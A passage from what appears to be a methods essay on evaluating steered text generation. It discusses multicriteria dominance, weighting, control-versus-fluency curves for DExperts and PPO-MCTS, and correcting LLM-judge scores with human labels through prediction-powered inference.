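One rule is to prefer a method only if it dominates its rival, meaning that it is no worse on any measure and better on at least one. No method in the table dominates another, so the rule doesn't eliminate even the unsteered model. The rule avoids arbitrary weights but often gives no verdict, and every added measure makes a verdict less likely. PPO-MCTS doesn't dominate PPO even on the automatic measures, because its dist-2 is slightly lower.

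Chance differences in scores can also make one method appear to dominate another, or hide the fact that it does. The evalstats software, which Arawjo (2026) presents in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, accounts for this when it compares methods on two measures. It labels each method as dominated, undominated or ambiguous.

Averaging everything into one score puts B first, although a quarter of its text isn't fluent and a quarter is off topic. If fluency counts double, A comes first with 83.3% and B drops to third with 80.8%. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, and readers may disagree with them.

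Measures in different units need rescaling before they can be averaged, which adds another problem. A common method gives the best result a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. Perplexities of 20, 30 and 40 then become 1, 0.5 and 0. If a poor method with a perplexity of 120 is added, the original three become 1, 0.9 and 0.8. Their differences in fluency now affect the average much less, so adding the poor method can change which of the others has the best average.

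For most uses of guided decoding, the share of outputs that meet every criterion is probably the best headline figure, as long as the separate results appear next to it. A margin is better when one property must not get worse, such as toxicity in a method meant to improve sentiment.

### A dominance test with human ratings

Few researchers use formal methods to combine several criteria. Garces Arias and colleagues found that the share of text-generation papers with a true multicriteria comparison fell from 10.2% in 2022 to 7.6% in 2024, while the share using both automatic and human evaluation rose from 39.5% to 45.2%.

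Their own study extends the dominance rule to whole distributions of scores. It covers 300 texts, made up of 250 continuations that Qwen2.5-7B wrote with five decoding methods and the original human continuation of each of the 50 prompts. Each text has a combined automatic score, Q\*Text, and a grade from 1 to 5 from each of the two raters.

These scores are hard to combine because differences in Q\*Text can be compared by size, while the step from grade 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. The researchers therefore consider every way of assigning values to texts that respects the order of the grades and the order and size of differences in Q\*Text. One decoding method dominates another only if its average value is at least as high under every such assignment.

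Suppose one method produces an excellent text and a poor one, while another produces two middling texts. A reader who mainly wants to avoid poor text would choose the second method, while one who cares more about getting excellent text would choose the first. Neither method dominates, so both remain reasonable choices.

The study tested whether human writing belongs in that set. All five comparisons with the decoding methods were significant at the 5% level, and the researchers concluded that none of the methods dominates human writing. Human text may therefore still be the best choice for some readers, which is a weaker claim than that people wrote better. The test also didn't rank the five decoding methods, none of which steered text towards a goal.

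The conclusion is fragile because it remains significant only if at most one of the 50 prompts comes from a different population than the test assumes, and the prompts already came from two sources. Both raters also wrote the study. Their weighted kappa, an agreement measure that penalizes larger disagreements more, was only 0.324, though 82.7% of their grades were within one point of each other.

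The method also retains some arbitrary weights. Q\*Text is a weighted average with penalties for extreme values, and its designers tuned nine parameters to match earlier human ratings. A stricter version would treat perplexity, coherence and diversity as separate criteria, but having more criteria would make dominance harder to establish.

### Control strength against fluency

Most guided decoding methods have a setting that trades fluency for control, so a single result shows only one of many possible compromises. Liu and colleagues tested values of this setting in DExperts, called α, from −3.4 to 3.4 on 1,000 neutral prompts and plotted the share of positive text against perplexity. As α moves away from zero in either direction, the corresponding sentiment and the perplexity both increase smoothly.

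They chose 3.2 for positive steering and −3.2 for negative steering because the curve flattens near these values, so further losses of fluency bring smaller gains in sentiment. For toxicity, they made a similar plot with values from 1.0 to 2.2 and chose 2.0.

A value of 3.2 is sensible for neutral prompts, where DExperts already produced 94.5% positive text and had little room to improve. It may be less suitable for negative prompts, where the success rate was only 36.4% and stronger steering might have been worth the drawbacks. The tested range also ends just above 3.2, so the plot shows little about the effect of higher values.

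The published results for different sizes of expert show why single points can mislead. All three versions used α = 3.2:

| Size of expert and anti-expert | Success on negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 31.6% | 42.1 |
| Medium | 33.2% | 43.2 |
| Large | 36.4% | 45.8 |

Larger experts seem to steer better, but their text also has higher perplexity. Perhaps the small expert would reach 36.4% at the same perplexity with a slightly higher α, in which case size would bring no advantage. Checking this would require a curve of steering success against perplexity for each expert size, plotted by varying α.

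A fair comparison uses each method's whole curve and compares scores at equal perplexity, much as plots of reward against divergence are compared at equal divergence. Suppose one method scores 60% at a perplexity of 35 and 75% at 45, while a rival scores 72% at 40. A straight line between the first method's two points gives about 67.5% at a perplexity of 40, so the rival is better at equal fluency, even though the first method has the higher top score. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much fluency the user is willing to lose.

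A plot of two measures can still leave out a third that matters. In a version of PPO-MCTS with 10 simulations per token, lowering the temperature for the final choice of token from 2.0 to 1.0 raised the success rate from 79.0% to 84.2% and improved perplexity. But it also reduced diversity, with dist-2 falling from 0.71 to 0.64. Liu and colleagues kept the higher temperature to make the outputs about as varied as those from plain PPO. Drawing the curve at a fixed level of diversity would make that choice visible.

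Perplexity is the most convenient axis, but human ratings of topicality at three or four strengths would be more informative for sentiment steering, since PPO-MCTS seems to have lost quality in topicality. Researchers should also choose the final strength on prompts outside the test set, as Wu and colleagues did in AxBench.

### Correcting automatic scores with human labels

Decision rules and curves can't repair a biased score. But if people label a small random sample of the outputs, researchers can estimate the bias and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For an average, such as a success rate, the formula is

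corrected score = mean automatic score on all outputs + mean of (human − automatic) on the labelled outputs

Suppose a sentiment classifier accepts 87% of 10,000 continuations. In a random sample of 200 of them, it accepts 86% and people accept 74%. The corrected success rate is 87% + (74% − 86%) = 75%. This is one point above the human figure because the classifier accepted a slightly smaller share of the sample than of the full set.

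The uncertainty depends mainly on how much the two kinds of label differ from text to text:

95% margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (automatic − human) ÷ n + variance of automatic ÷ N)

Here n is the number of labelled outputs and N the number with only automatic scores. Suppose that, of the 200 labelled texts, the classifier accepts 30 that people reject and rejects 6 that people accept. The combined estimate then has a margin of error of 5.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the human labels alone. The classifier adds little precision here because it disagrees with people too often. The main benefit of combining the results is that it corrects the classifier's acceptance rate of 87%, which is too high.

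With a worse classifier, the corrected margin could even be wider than the human one. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the automatic scores a weight λ:

corrected score = human mean on the labelled outputs + λ × (automatic mean on all outputs − automatic mean on the labelled outputs)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the classifier. The data determine the best weight, which is about 0.6 in the example. The estimate becomes 74.6% with a margin of 5.3 points.

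Arawjo expresses the benefit as the number of human labels that would give the same precision without the automatic scores:

effective labels = n ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

In this formula, N is the total number of outputs, and ρ is the correlation between human and automatic labels. In the example, ρ² is 0.23, so 200 human labels are worth about 259. If ρ² were 0.4, the minimum Arawjo recommends aiming for, they would be worth about 329. Arawjo considers an AI judge not worth the trouble if ρ² is below 0.2.

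The correction is still needed when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, tests on uncorrected scores gave the most false positives when most measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call almost perfect. A likely reason is that when a judge makes little random error, even a small systematic bias looks statistically significant.

Arawjo also simulates an AI judge that rewards length. The example compares two versions of a writing tool on 60 items, and the version with plainer, shorter text is truly better by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge's scores showed almost no difference (−0.08), despite an agreement of 0.83 with human labels. Correcting the scores with 15 labelled items per version gave a gain of 1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per version in practice.

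In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested such corrections on real votes. They took three pairs of chat models from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They kept 10% of the votes as human labels, had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the remaining comparisons, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win rate. Intervals from PPI++ contained it close to 90% of the time in all six.

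The correction prevented false confidence, but the corrected intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, too wide to separate models with true win rates between 45% and 52%. An ordinary 90% interval from the same 41 to 49 human votes alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide, so the automatic judges added no precision. On some pairs, they were not much better than guessing.

Its guarantee also requires the labelled texts to be a random sample of the outputs. Hand-picked suspicious texts are useful for finding a classifier's faults, but including them in the average would exaggerate its bias. Researchers also have to settle the judge's instructions before looking at the labelled texts, because otherwise the judge would make fewer errors on those texts than on the rest.

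Each method in a comparison needs its own human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections can fail when several models share one set of labels, because a judge's error rates can differ between models. Suppose the sentiment classifier overrates PPO-MCTS by 12 points and PPO by 4, perhaps because the search finds blunter wording. PPO-MCTS's 34-point gain over PPO would then shrink to 26 points.

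We can't tell from the published human comparisons whether this happened. Raters chose the more positive of two continuations, but the correction requires them to label each continuation as positive or not, as the classifier does. Labelling one continuation from each method for 200 random prompts would take only 400 judgements per rater.

Toxicity needs far more labels because the standard scores depend on the worst of 25 continuations. To correct a toxicity probability directly, raters would have to read all 25 continuations for each sampled prompt, or 2,500 per method for 100 prompts. Correcting the toxic fraction takes far fewer labels because that fraction is an average over individual continuations.
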